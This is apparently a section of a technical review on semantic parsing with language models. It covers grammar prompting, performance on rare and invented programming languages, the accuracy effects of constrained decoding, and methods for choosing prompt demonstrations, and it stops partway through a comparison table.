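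### Putting the grammar in the prompt

Some developers can't replace their domain-specific language because other software depends on it, but they usually have its grammar and can include it in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* that adding the full grammar didn't improve results. Their method instead gives each demonstration its own small grammar, containing only the rules that its output needs.

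A program can produce these small grammars automatically, by parsing each reference output with the full grammar and keeping the rules it used. Given a new request *x*, the model writes a small grammar first and then an output that follows it. If *G* is the full grammar and *D* now contains the demonstrations with their grammars, the two steps are

$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{G' \subseteq G}\; p_{\theta}(G' \mid x, D), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_{\theta}(y \mid \hat{G}, x, D)$$

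For "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM", the model might write:

```
event      ::= "CreateEvent(" constraint ")"
constraint ::= "(&" constraint constraint ")"
             | "(start_?" date time ")" | "(attendee_?" attendee ")"
date       ::= "Wednesday"
time       ::= "NumberPM(3)"
attendee   ::= "FindManager(" attendee ")" | "Jean"
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. Before the model starts writing the program, it has already selected `FindManager` rather than, say, a search for a person called "Jean's manager". The approach relies on the model's familiarity with this notation for grammars. The training data may not have included the calendar language, but it probably included the notation, which is standard in computer science textbooks.

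Wang and colleagues tested Codex with 16 to 32 fixed demonstrations. In the table, SMCalFlow scores measure program match, and the others measure execution accuracy.

| Prompt | GeoQuery | SMCalFlow | Overnight, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 81.5% | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| With small grammars | 87.5% | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| With the correct grammar for each test request | 96.1% | 80.0% | 94.2% |

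The gains of three to six points are small compared with those from switching to Python. The last row is more informative, because it shows that Codex, when given the right grammar rules, assembled them correctly most of the time, even in a language it almost certainly didn't know. Those rules contain much of the answer, including names and times, so the row overstates how well the model handles syntax. Still, choosing the right functions seems to have been harder for Codex than putting the brackets in the right places.

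Grammar prompting helped most when the labelled examples left out some functions. Wang and colleagues removed every example of eight GeoQuery functions, including `smallest` and `count`, to simulate an application that has just gained new features. Ordinary prompting scored 63.3%, while grammar prompting scored 90.8% with the full grammar, including the missing functions, at the top of the prompt. Functions with names as descriptive as `smallest` hardly need a demonstration once the grammar lists them.

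Grammar prompting did not improve results for SQL or regular expressions, which models see often in pretraining. It did not always help with other languages either. On samples of 100 GeoQuery questions, it raised GPT-4's score from 85% to 98% but lowered that of Google's PaLM 2 from 90% to 87%.

### Rare and invented languages since 2025

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer models write Python far better, but they can still do badly in a language that was rare in their training data.

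Huawei released Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language, in June 2024, so little Cangjie code exists to learn from. For *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), Shen, Cheng and colleagues translated 155 standard Python exercises into Cangjie. They gave three models the task alone, the task with retrieved passages of the official documentation, or the task with the documentation and the chance to run code and try again.

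| Help given | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| Documentation | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Documentation and running code | 63.2% | 73.6% | 81.9% |

Strong models have scored 85% to 95% on the Python originals, so the drop from Python was large without help and much smaller with it. Even with help, Claude failed 28 of the exercises, and in 21 of those its final program didn't compile. Some of the improvement in the last row comes from having up to 15 turns and a set of test cases to check against, which would help in any language.

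Shen and colleagues also compared these systems with small models fine-tuned on Cangjie. A fine-tuned model of 6.7 billion parameters scored 34.8% on the same exercises, well below all the large models with documentation. On translating Java into Cangjie, however, a fine-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters scored 61.2%, while the best of the three large models prompted with documentation alone scored 57.6%. The prompted models scored higher than the fine-tuned model only when they could run their code.

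*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a far larger penalty for esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory, Befunge-98 lays its programs out on a grid, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models, from early 2026, solved all 80 problems in Python. With full documentation in the prompt, the highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 after feedback from running its code. In the esoteric languages, no model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter, and three demonstrations raised scores by less than a percentage point on average.

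Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse largely to scarcity, but their own figures fit that explanation poorly. GitHub has 2,028 projects labelled Brainfuck, 125 labelled Whitespace and 86 labelled Befunge-98. Models scored best in Befunge-98, the rarest of the three, and all scored zero in Whitespace. The languages are also difficult by design, and even a person who had memorised the Brainfuck manual would struggle to sort a list in it. Newer models may do better, but their scores would be just as hard to interpret because the languages are both rare and difficult.

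An invented language can also be easy. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed one for transforming tables of data, with English keywords and a single way to write each operation:

```
FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
```

No model had been trained on Anka before. Given a guide of about 100 lines, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote Anka that parsed 99.9% of the time and solved 95.8% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% in Python. The lead comes entirely from ten multi-step tasks, on which the model scored 100% in Anka and 60% in Python. It did slightly better in Python on the rest. The overall figures also leave out 20 tasks that Al Mazrouei wrote to provoke errors. A benchmark this small, by the language's own designer, is weak evidence that Anka is better than Python, but decent evidence that a small model can learn a simple, readable language from a few pages of instructions.

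### Tokens, syntax, names or documentation?

Anka and Whitespace are both close to absent from pretraining text, yet models wrote Anka almost perfectly and Whitespace not at all. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the failure on Whitespace, and the experiments give some evidence about other possible causes.

Unfamiliar tokens are the weakest explanation. Dataflow and Dataflow-Simple share odd names such as `NextDOW`, but accuracy was almost three times as high in Dataflow-Simple. Sharma and Chopra also ruled out tokenization as the cause of the zero scores in Whitespace. A cleaner test would keep a grammar fixed and change only its symbols, which is possible with artificial languages like those Ghosh and colleagues used.

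The evidence for familiar syntax is much better. In Bogin and colleagues' four main tests, Python without any description beat the original languages by 15 to 35 points. Madaan and colleagues found that a code-trained model gained most on arrows when the graph looked like code. The range of familiar syntax seems fairly broad, since Codex handled Lisp-like notation and GPT-3.5 handled Dataflow-Simple.

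Names are harder to assess because none of these studies varied them alone. Bogin and colleagues kept the original names of properties and constants where they could, which limits how much of Python's lead could come from names. But they couldn't keep all of them. GeoQuery's original language has functions called `loc_2` and `traverse_1`, whose purpose is hard to guess from their names, while the Python version has attributes such as `high_point`. Replacing every name in the Python version with a meaningless one, and changing nothing else, would show how much names matter.

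Documentation clearly helps when the model lacks a fact, such as whether a function exists or how Cangjie's syntax works. It helps much less when the hard part is applying the facts, as in Brainfuck. The form of the documentation matters too. Codex did not improve when given only a full grammar, which shows how expressions fit together but not what they do. GPT-3.5 gained 23 points on GeoQuery from a list that explained each function in English.

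A developer who can choose the output language should therefore write a small Python interface with descriptive names and put its definitions in the prompt. This takes some programming, but far fewer labelled examples than training usually needs. With one demonstration and a description, GPT-3.5 reached about 80% on a GeoQuery test of new combinations. A developer tied to an awkward existing language has a stronger reason to train, since using such a language lowered fine-tuned BART's score so little. Bogin and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on their Python programs, so we can't tell from their results how much a trained parser would gain from switching to Python.

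## Does forcing well-formed output make it more accurate?

A developer who has a grammar for the output language can also enforce it while the model generates, a method called constrained decoding. Shin and colleagues used it to keep GPT-3's paraphrases convertible. It guarantees output that a program can read, but since 2024 researchers have disagreed about whether it makes the answers worse. Their experiments conflict less than they seem to. Enforcing a format helps when the model would otherwise break it and a program would reject the result. Most of the reported harm comes from asking for the format in the prompt, or from leaving the model no room to work out its answer.

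### How a grammar blocks tokens

Before the system chooses each token, a parser uses the grammar and the output so far to find every token that could still lead to a complete, legal output. The system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that this works with any way of choosing tokens, including beam search.

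Suppose a model is parsing the Anthony Ford request and has so far produced `[IN:SEND_MESSAGE [SL:`. It gives a probability of 0.5 to RECIPIENT, 0.1 to TYPE_CONTENT, and 0.4 to slot names that the scheme doesn't allow in this intent. (For simplicity, treat each name as one token.) The mask removes the 0.4, and rescaling raises RECIPIENT to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and TYPE_CONTENT to 0.17. In general, if *A* is the set of legal next tokens after the partial output *y*₍<t₎, the new probability of a legal token *v* is

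$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha(y_{<t})}, \qquad \alpha(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v' \in A} p(v' \mid y_{<t})$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α the feasible mass. It is 0.6 in this example and close to 1 when the model follows the format without help.

The system needs the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide in 2023. Several companies now offer constrained modes, but often for a limited range of formats. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) could constrain the output of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast only to JSON, a common notation for labelled data.

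Tokens also don't line up with the units of a grammar. A model may normally produce a quotation mark and the letter after it as a single token. A mask that accepts only tokens matching one grammar unit forces the model to split them into two tokens, which is unusual for it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy.

### Why masking can favour the wrong output

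A mask checks whether a token can lead to a legal output, but not how likely it is to do so. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%. After A, only 10% of the model's probability goes to legal outputs, while after B all of it does. Masking still leaves the tokens at 60% and 40%, because both can lead to a legal output.

Now suppose we let the model generate freely many times and keep only the legal outputs. Outputs that start with A and turn out legal make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of the total, and those that start with B make up 0.4. Among the legal outputs, A's share is therefore 0.06/0.46, or 13%. This is what it means to condition the model on a legal output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula, in which *h* is the probability that free generation from a given point ends in a legal output:

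$$p(v \mid y_{<t},\, \text{legal}) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(y_{<t}\,v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

The difference can be larger still. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, under a grammar that allows only 00000 and strings starting with 1. All 17 legal strings are equally likely under the model, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and masking then forces the rest to be 0.

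Something similar can happen in semantic parsing. GPT-3 began its unconstrained paraphrase for important meetings with "meeting whose label is important". If a grammar allows "whose" only before dates, lengths and attendees, the mask will accept "whose" and then force the sentence to continue with one of those. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs. Parsing also requires only the most probable legal output, and conditioning doesn't change which legal output is most probable, so a wide enough search can find it without knowing *h*.

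Computing *h* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible completions, which is impractical. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model that learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. On average, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, and it took at most 25% longer. Their test grammars included one for database queries, but a closer match to the model's own probabilities doesn't guarantee more correct queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask switched on, rewarding it for good complete outputs. That could teach the model to avoid bad beginnings, but it gives up the main convenience of prompting, which is not having to train the model.

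Despite this bias, masking never makes a complete legal output less likely. The output's probability under masking is its original probability divided by the feasible mass at each step, and that mass is never more than 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to prove that masking doesn't reduce expected accuracy, provided the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer.

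In the example with A and B, masking raises the total probability of legal outputs that start with A from 0.06 to 0.6, while the total for those that start with B stays at 0.4. If the correct output starts with B, masking doesn't make it more likely, whereas conditioning would more than double its probability. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, masking doesn't change the output if the model's unmasked output is already legal.

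So if masking lowers a score, either the mask blocked outputs that the scorer would have accepted, or something besides the mask changed.

### Parsers with little training data gain the most

The BenchCLAMP experiments of Roy and colleagues measured what constraints add to fine-tuned parsers. They trained five models on datasets of several sizes and ran each with and without a grammar. These are the accuracy scores for BART on SMCalFlow, on MTOP, and on TreeDST, another collection of conversations with an assistant:

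| Labelled examples | SMCalFlow, free | SMCalFlow, constrained | TreeDST, free | TreeDST, constrained | MTOP, free | MTOP, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 42.5% | 52.0% | 61.1% | 57.8% | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 68.1% | 71.4% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Full training set | 82.2% | 83.0% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

BART gained four to nine points from being forced to produce well-formed output with 500 training examples, and almost nothing with the full training sets. Averaged over models and datasets, the gain was 2.7 points with the smallest training sets and less than one point with the largest. A model trained on enough examples evidently learns the rules for well-formed output.

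The constrained parser lost half a point on MTOP with full training because its grammar was incomplete. Roy and colleagues built the grammars from the training data, and the MTOP grammar covered only 96.6% of the reference answers in the test set. The constrained parser could not produce the other 3.4%.

The gains with 500 examples are also slightly overstated, because the grammar came from the full training set. When Roy and colleagues built the grammar from only those 500 examples, it still gave most of the benefit. It raised the SMCalFlow score of T5-large, another fine-tuned model, from 42.6% to 45.6%, compared with 46.3% for the grammar from the full set.

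For some tasks, even fine-tuned models needed the constraint. A syntactic parse has to account for every word in the sentence, and the fine-tuned models broke this rule so often that Roy and colleagues did not report scores without the constraint.

They did not report unconstrained scores for GPT-3 or Codex either. Without a grammar, the search followed so many invalid paths that it became slow and expensive. They call constraints essential for prompted models, but their results don't show how much accuracy the constraints added.

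### The rules that prompted models break

In *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jean and colleagues (2023) measured this for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They rewrote TOPv2, a dataset of assistant requests, so that each answer became a function call with named arguments. They gave the model ten randomly chosen demonstrations from the right domain and tested it on 1,600 requests.

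| Rule broken | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| The call must have valid syntax | 0.6% |
| The function must exist | 9.8% |
| The argument must exist | 3.0% |
| The argument must belong to the function | 12.1% |

The categories overlap because an argument can't belong to a function that doesn't exist. The model very rarely produced bad syntax, and more often produced a plausible name that the application didn't have. For "show me wrecks to avoid on the interstate", it called `GET_INFO_WRECKS`, apparently by analogy with the real function `GET_INFO_TRAFFIC`. For "show my alarms for tomorrow", it called `SHOW_ALARMS` because none of the demonstrations included the real name, `GET_ALARM`.

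Wang and colleagues then masked every token that would break one of these rules. Violations fell to zero, but exact match rose only from 22.9% to 24.2%. Without the mask, roughly one output in eight had broken a rule, and masking turned only about a tenth of those into correct calls. Masking also made generation about 20% slower.

The request "Add reminder feed sparky 6pm daily" needs a second function call inside the first to express the repeating time, but GPT-NeoX put everything into a single call and invented an argument called `AMOUNT` for "6pm". A mask can block `AMOUNT`, but the model still has to produce the nested call. GPT-NeoX got 7.0% of nested requests right, compared with 34.7% of flat ones. Bai and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o-mini's MTOP errors were structural, but this doesn't show how many a grammar could fix, because a parse can have the wrong structure and still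 follow the grammar.

Choosing better demonstrations helped far more. When Wang and colleagues searched a small labelled pool for demonstrations similar to each request, exact match reached 37.7%. Adding the mask removed the remaining violations but did not change the score.

By contrast, constraints had raised GPT-3's average on Overnight by 14 points when it generated canonical utterances, though some of that gain came from beam search. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of mistakes made on each dataset. A canonical utterance has to use the grammar's exact wording, so GPT-3 could interpret a question correctly and still produce wording the grammar doesn't allow. Masking disallowed tokens can fix that error. On TOPv2, an invented function name was often a sign that the model had misinterpreted the request or hadn't been shown the right function.

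### Reports of harm

The dispute about harm began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Most of their tests involved reasoning or classification and used JSON only to package the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they compared free text with a prompt that asked for JSON containing a reason and an answer. With JSON, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 49.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

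That comparison used only an instruction, without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but its JSON for these problems failed to parse 60% of the time. Invalid output, which a mask would have prevented, probably explains much of the drop.

Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response, so it answered without working anything out first. With GPT-4o-mini, they tried a newer setting that enforces the exact fields of a given schema. It beat the plain instruction to use JSON on all three reasoning tasks, including GSM8K (91.7% to 87.2%), but free text was still ahead on two of the three. For classification, where the answer is one of a fixed list, JSON mode matched free text or did better.

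Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They had six open models solve maths, science and logic problems in free text, in one of four formats without a mask, and in the same formats with a mask. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask was added. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but validity did not count towards accuracy, because the scoring also accepted correct answers in broken formats.

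The accuracy loss from asking for a format in the prompt may be disappearing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when asked for one, and sometimes did better. But using a mask to enforce XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition maths by 59 points, and the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON didn't cause this problem, and Lee and colleagues suspect the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

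### Small models and drafts

Reddy and colleagues explain accuracy losses in small models by low feasible mass, meaning that the model gives little probability to the tokens the format allows. A model about to answer a maths problem would normally start with a word such as "The", so it may give the opening brace of a JSON object very little probability. The mask forces the brace anyway, then a quotation mark and a field name. By the time the model reaches the answer, it is continuing text to which it had given a low probability.

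One remedy is to have the model write an unconstrained draft, then add that draft to its input before it generates the constrained answer. On GSM8K, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. Average accuracy across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

The draft clearly helped, but the results don't establish that low feasible mass caused the original errors, because a draft also gives the model room to work through the problem. One example asks for *x* given 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. The directly constrained model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. With a draft, it correctly answered 14. The first attempt seems to have stopped halfway through the calculation, which could happen in any format that requires an immediate answer.

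In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found accuracy losses in models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised valid output from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers given without the schema were in JSON that a program couldn't use. Counting only usable answers, accuracy fell by one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema.

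Ray's most worrying result comes from a calendar test. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 91.5% of 200 meeting requests right when prompted to produce JSON without a mask, but 48.0% when Ray enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone is a poor explanation, because all 200 unconstrained outputs were already valid. A mask that allowed everything the validity check allowed would have had almost nothing to block. The tool may have enforced something stricter, such as a fixed field order or spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray did not isolate the cause. The result is still a good reason to test the constrained system itself, since the schema would have given a developer no reason to expect this failure.

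### The same prompt with and without a mask

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on maths problems and the last-letter task, keeping the prompt and expected format fixed and changing only the mask. Masking matched or beat free generation in all their main comparisons. Some masks enforced only the format, while others also ruled out answers that couldn't be right, which added as much as 17.4 points.

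The 17.4-point gain came from Llama 3 8B, which solved the last-letter task in free text and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format alone didn't change its score of 53.6%. The score rose to 71.0% only when the mask also required exactly four letters, the correct length because each question has four names. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". When the mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, it added the missing "a".

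Enforcing the format helped even more with models that often broke it. When Qwen3.5-9B had to put its reasoning and answer in JSON, its score rose from 23.1% to 86.7%. But Nguyen and colleagues counted any departure from the requested format as a failure, even valid JSON inside the code-block markers that chatbots often add. A developer could remove those markers with a line of code, so some of the gain reflects strict scoring.

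The table shows how much the results depend on what changed and how each study treated a correct answer in a broken format.

| Comparison | Correct answer in a broken format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: ask for a format | counts | 61.5% | 57.3% |
| Lee and colleagues: add a mask | counts | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Ray: enforce an answer-only schema | counts | 19.7% | 11.0% |
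| Ray: the same outputs, usable answers only | doesn't count | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: enforce JSON, Qwen3.5-9B | doesn't count | 23.1% | 86.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: enforce JSON, Llama 3 8B | doesn't count | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: also require four letters, Llama 3 8B | doesn't count | 53.6% | 71.0% |

These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured whether the model could still find the answer, while Nguyen and colleagues measured whether it gave the answer in the required form. A mask can lower the first score by blocking correct answers written in broken JSON, and raise the second by keeping the JSON valid. This difference doesn't explain GPT-5.4 nano's failure in XML or Ray's calendar test, but in both cases the constrained tool may have changed more than a simple mask would.

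For semantic parsing, strict scoring is usually the right choice, because a program can't run a malformed query. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to formats used to present an answer, whereas in semantic parsing the query is the answer. They also note that grammars have improved accuracy in logical parsing. A developer with a complete grammar should therefore normally use it, and if a request requires reasoning, let the model reason freely before the constrained output begins.

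### Legal output with the wrong meaning

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling functions, and scored valid form and correct content separately. All outputs fitted the schema with constraints, compared with 78.6% to 100% without them, depending on the model.

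Content also improved. With one constraint tool, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters rose from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, overtaking the unconstrained 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.78 (and 0.99 when constrained). There were only 14 tasks, so one task can change a score by 0.07, and small differences mean little. A second tool raised the smaller model only to 0.93, even though the schemas were the same and the model always took the most probable token, so the two tools probably didn't allow exactly the same tokens. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that a well-matched constraint helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than it helped a 32-billion-parameter model.

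A mask can correct the format of a value, but the output can still be incomplete or meaningless. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required a number. The prices themselves were correct, so forcing a number raised both models' scores on that task from 0 to 1. Another task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, called only the search function, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted one call as a complete answer. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls under one of the constrained-decoding tools and got full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

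A more detailed constraint could prevent some of these errors. The schema could require two calls for that task, just as Nguyen and colleagues required four letters. Roy and colleagues added each database's table and column names to their SQL grammar so that the model couldn't invent a column. But a constraint can rule out only what the developer knows to be wrong before reading the request. A grammar has to allow GET_MESSAGE even when the user meant SEND_MESSAGE, and a query for the meetings Alice attends even when the user asked for those she doesn't, because either could be correct for another request.

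Constraints also make some errors harder to notice. If a model produces a malformed query, the program can reject it and try again or ask the user to rephrase. But a calendar that receives a valid request for a three-hour meeting will book it, even if the user wanted a different length. In Ray's main test, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% once the schema was enforced.

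## Which examples belong in the prompt, and how many must be labelled?

A mask can stop a model from inventing a function, but the model still has to choose the right function for each request. A prompted model learns to do this mostly from its demonstrations, whose usefulness is limited by the labelled pool they come from. On semantic parsing, enlarging that pool has raised accuracy far more than switching between good retrievers.

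### Eight demonstrations from pools of different sizes

Bai and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They compared pool sizes on MTOP and five other datasets, always giving GPT-4o-mini eight demonstrations and changing only the size of the pool. The small pools were random draws of 16 or 64 training examples, and their scores are averages over three draws.

| Dataset | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 | Full training set | Size of full set |
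|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 23.0% | 53.7% | 75.0% | about 700 |
| ATIS (air travel) | 27.3% | 42.5% | 75.5% | about 4,000 |
| MTOP (assistant requests) | 11.9% | 24.7% | 72.2% | about 15,700 |
| NCBI (disease names) | 61.2 | 67.7 | 77.7 | about 5,400 |
| TweetNER7 (entities in tweets) | 52.3 | 55.3 | 60.8 | about 7,100 |
| PHEE (effects of drugs) | 56.6 | 60.2 | 64.7 | about 2,900 |

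The first three rows give exact match on semantic parsing, where the full pool added 48 to 60 points. The last three give span F1 on extracting entities or event details, where the full pool added 8 to 17 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, also gained more on parsing (47 to 55 points) than on extraction (5 to 18).

Part of the difference comes from the measures, since F1, unlike exact match, gives credit for a partly correct answer. But the tasks also differ in how much a model can infer without examples. NCBI has a single label, "disease", which is a concept GPT-4o-mini has already learned. MTOP has nearly 200 intents and slots, and 16 requests can show only a small fraction of them. This may also explain why 64 labelled examples raised GeoQuery's score more than half of the way from its lowest to its highest, but MTOP's only about a fifth of the way.

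Trained parsers still did better than GPT-4o-mini did with the full pool. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022), a fine-tuned T5 scored 90.3% on GeoQuery's standard test, and Roy and colleagues' fine-tuned BART scored 85.8% on MTOP. Both scores are about 14 or 15 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The exact gaps are uncertain because the studies used different test samples, but T5 and BART are much older models.

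### Finding examples that resemble the request

A large pool helps little if the system draws demonstrations from it at random. When Rubin and colleagues drew them at random from MTOP's full training set, most had nothing to do with the request, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, got 7.3% of requests right.

The simplest remedy is nearest-neighbour search. A small encoder model turns each sentence into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its overall meaning, and the system picks the labelled examples whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request. Liu and colleagues used this method with GPT-3 in 2021. With an encoder of this kind, GPT-Neo's score on MTOP rose to 48.7%. BM25, an older search method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, reached 52.9%.

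Both methods assume that similar sentences make good demonstrations. Rubin and colleagues instead trained a retriever to find examples that actually help the model. For each training request *x* with its correct parse *y*, they used BM25 to collect 50 candidates with similar parses. They then put each candidate *e* in a prompt by itself and measured how probable GPT-Neo found the correct parse:

$$s(e) = p(y \mid e, x)$$

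The five candidates with the highest scores became positive examples for training the retriever, and the five with the lowest became negative ones. The retriever consists of two encoders, one for requests and one for labelled examples. Training pushes up the inner product of a request's vector *u* and a helpful example's vector *v*⁺, compared with the vectors *v*⁻ of unhelpful examples, by minimising

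$$-\log \frac{\exp(u \cdot v^{+})}{\exp(u \cdot v^{+}) + \sum_{v^{-}} \exp(u \cdot v^{-})}$$

For a new request, the system only has to compute the request's vector and run a fast search through the pool's stored vectors. It needs the correct parse only during training. This retriever raised GPT-Neo's score on MTOP to 64.2%.

An example from Break, the dataset of compound questions, suggests what the retriever learned. For "Give the code of the airport with the least flights", it found "What is the code of the city with the most students?", which is on a different topic but needs almost the same steps. Another retriever, trained on word overlap between outputs, found "What destination has the fewest number of flights?". That question is closer in topic, but its answer lacks the final step of looking up a code. GPT-Neo got the original question right with the first retriever's demonstrations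 but wrong with the second's.

The choice of demonstrations mattered far more than model size. GPT-3 is about 65 times larger than GPT-Neo, but on a sample of 1,000 MTOP requests both scored 7.6% with random demonstrations. With demonstrations chosen by the learned retriever, GPT-Neo scored 63.6% and GPT-3 scored 62.6%.

Good demonstrations seem to work largely by giving the model a structure to copy. Rubin and colleagues masked the words that each MTOP parse took from its request, and checked whether the remaining structure also occurred in the prompt. It did for 84.5% of GPT-Neo's outputs, and 71.6% of those were correct, compared with 23.4% of the outputs with a new structure. Some of this gap must come from the requests themselves, because an unusual request is harder to parse and less likely to have a close match in the pool. Still, the figures help explain why pool size matters so much,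 since a larger pool is more likely to contain an example with the right structure.

### Covering every part of the request

Picking the most similar examples one by one can fill a prompt with near-duplicates. If a user wants to meet Jim's manager tomorrow, the closest examples may all be about meeting Jim tomorrow, and none of them will show how to look up a manager.

Levy and colleagues addressed this by trying to choose examples that together cover the pieces of the program that the request needs. They fine-tuned a T5 model to draft several candidate programs, and split each draft into connected fragments. For a question about the most populous state on the Mississippi, one fragment might find the largest population and another the states that a river crosses. Starting with the largest fragment, their algorithm picks the most similar training example that contains it, removes every fragment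 that example covers, and continues with the rest. To avoid repetition, it also discards any other example with the same program template.

On GeoQuery's standard test, Codex scored 53.7% with 24 random demonstrations, 86.3% with the 24 most similar ones and 88.7% with a covering set. Each run used only 100 questions, so the difference between the last two scores could be noise. Choosing the covering set also requires a fine-tuned T5, which scored 90.3% on this test on its own, so a developer who expects only ordinary questions may as well use the T5. A simpler version that covers the words of the question needs no trained model and scored 89.0%. Covering sets help more when a request combines familiar parts in a new way.

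Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, applied the same idea to tokens, with no training on the task. An existing language model gives every token a vector that reflects its meaning in context. For each token in the new request, the method finds the most similar token in any of the chosen demonstrations, then adds up the similarities. If **x**ᵢ is the vector of the request's *i*-th token and **z**ⱼ that of the *j*-th token in demonstration *z*, the coverage of the request by a set *Z* is

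$$\text{coverage}(x, Z) = \sum_{i} \; \max_{z \in Z} \; \max_{j} \; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j$$

Suppose the request is "Meet Jim's manager tomorrow", the prompt has room for two demonstrations, and the pool has three candidates. These similarities are invented, and the table leaves out the possessive ending:

| Candidate | Meet | Jim | manager | tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
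| A: "Meet Jim tomorrow" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| B: "See Jim tomorrow" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C: "Email Doug's boss" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Ranking the candidates separately would select A and B. The greedy algorithm also starts with A, because it has the highest total, but then calculates how much each remaining candidate would add. B adds nothing, since A already covers every word at least as well. C raises the coverage of "manager" from 0.2 to 0.9, so the total for A and C is 3.9. The algorithm picks C, and the prompt now shows the function `FindManager`, which the model would otherwise have had to guess. No remaining candidate could raise the total, so if there were room for a third demonstration, the algorithm would start a new round of coverage and pick B.

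Checking every possible set of demonstrations would take far too long with a real pool. The greedy method is a reasonable substitute because each added demonstration helps less as the set grows, and under that condition the method is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

The table compares the retrievers on ordinary requests, with the full training set or a large sample of it as the pool. The columns come, in order, from Rubin and colleagues; Gupta, Gardner and Singh; and Bai and colleagues.

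| Retriever | GPT-Neo, MTOP | Codex, SMCalFlow | GPT-4o-mini, MTOP |
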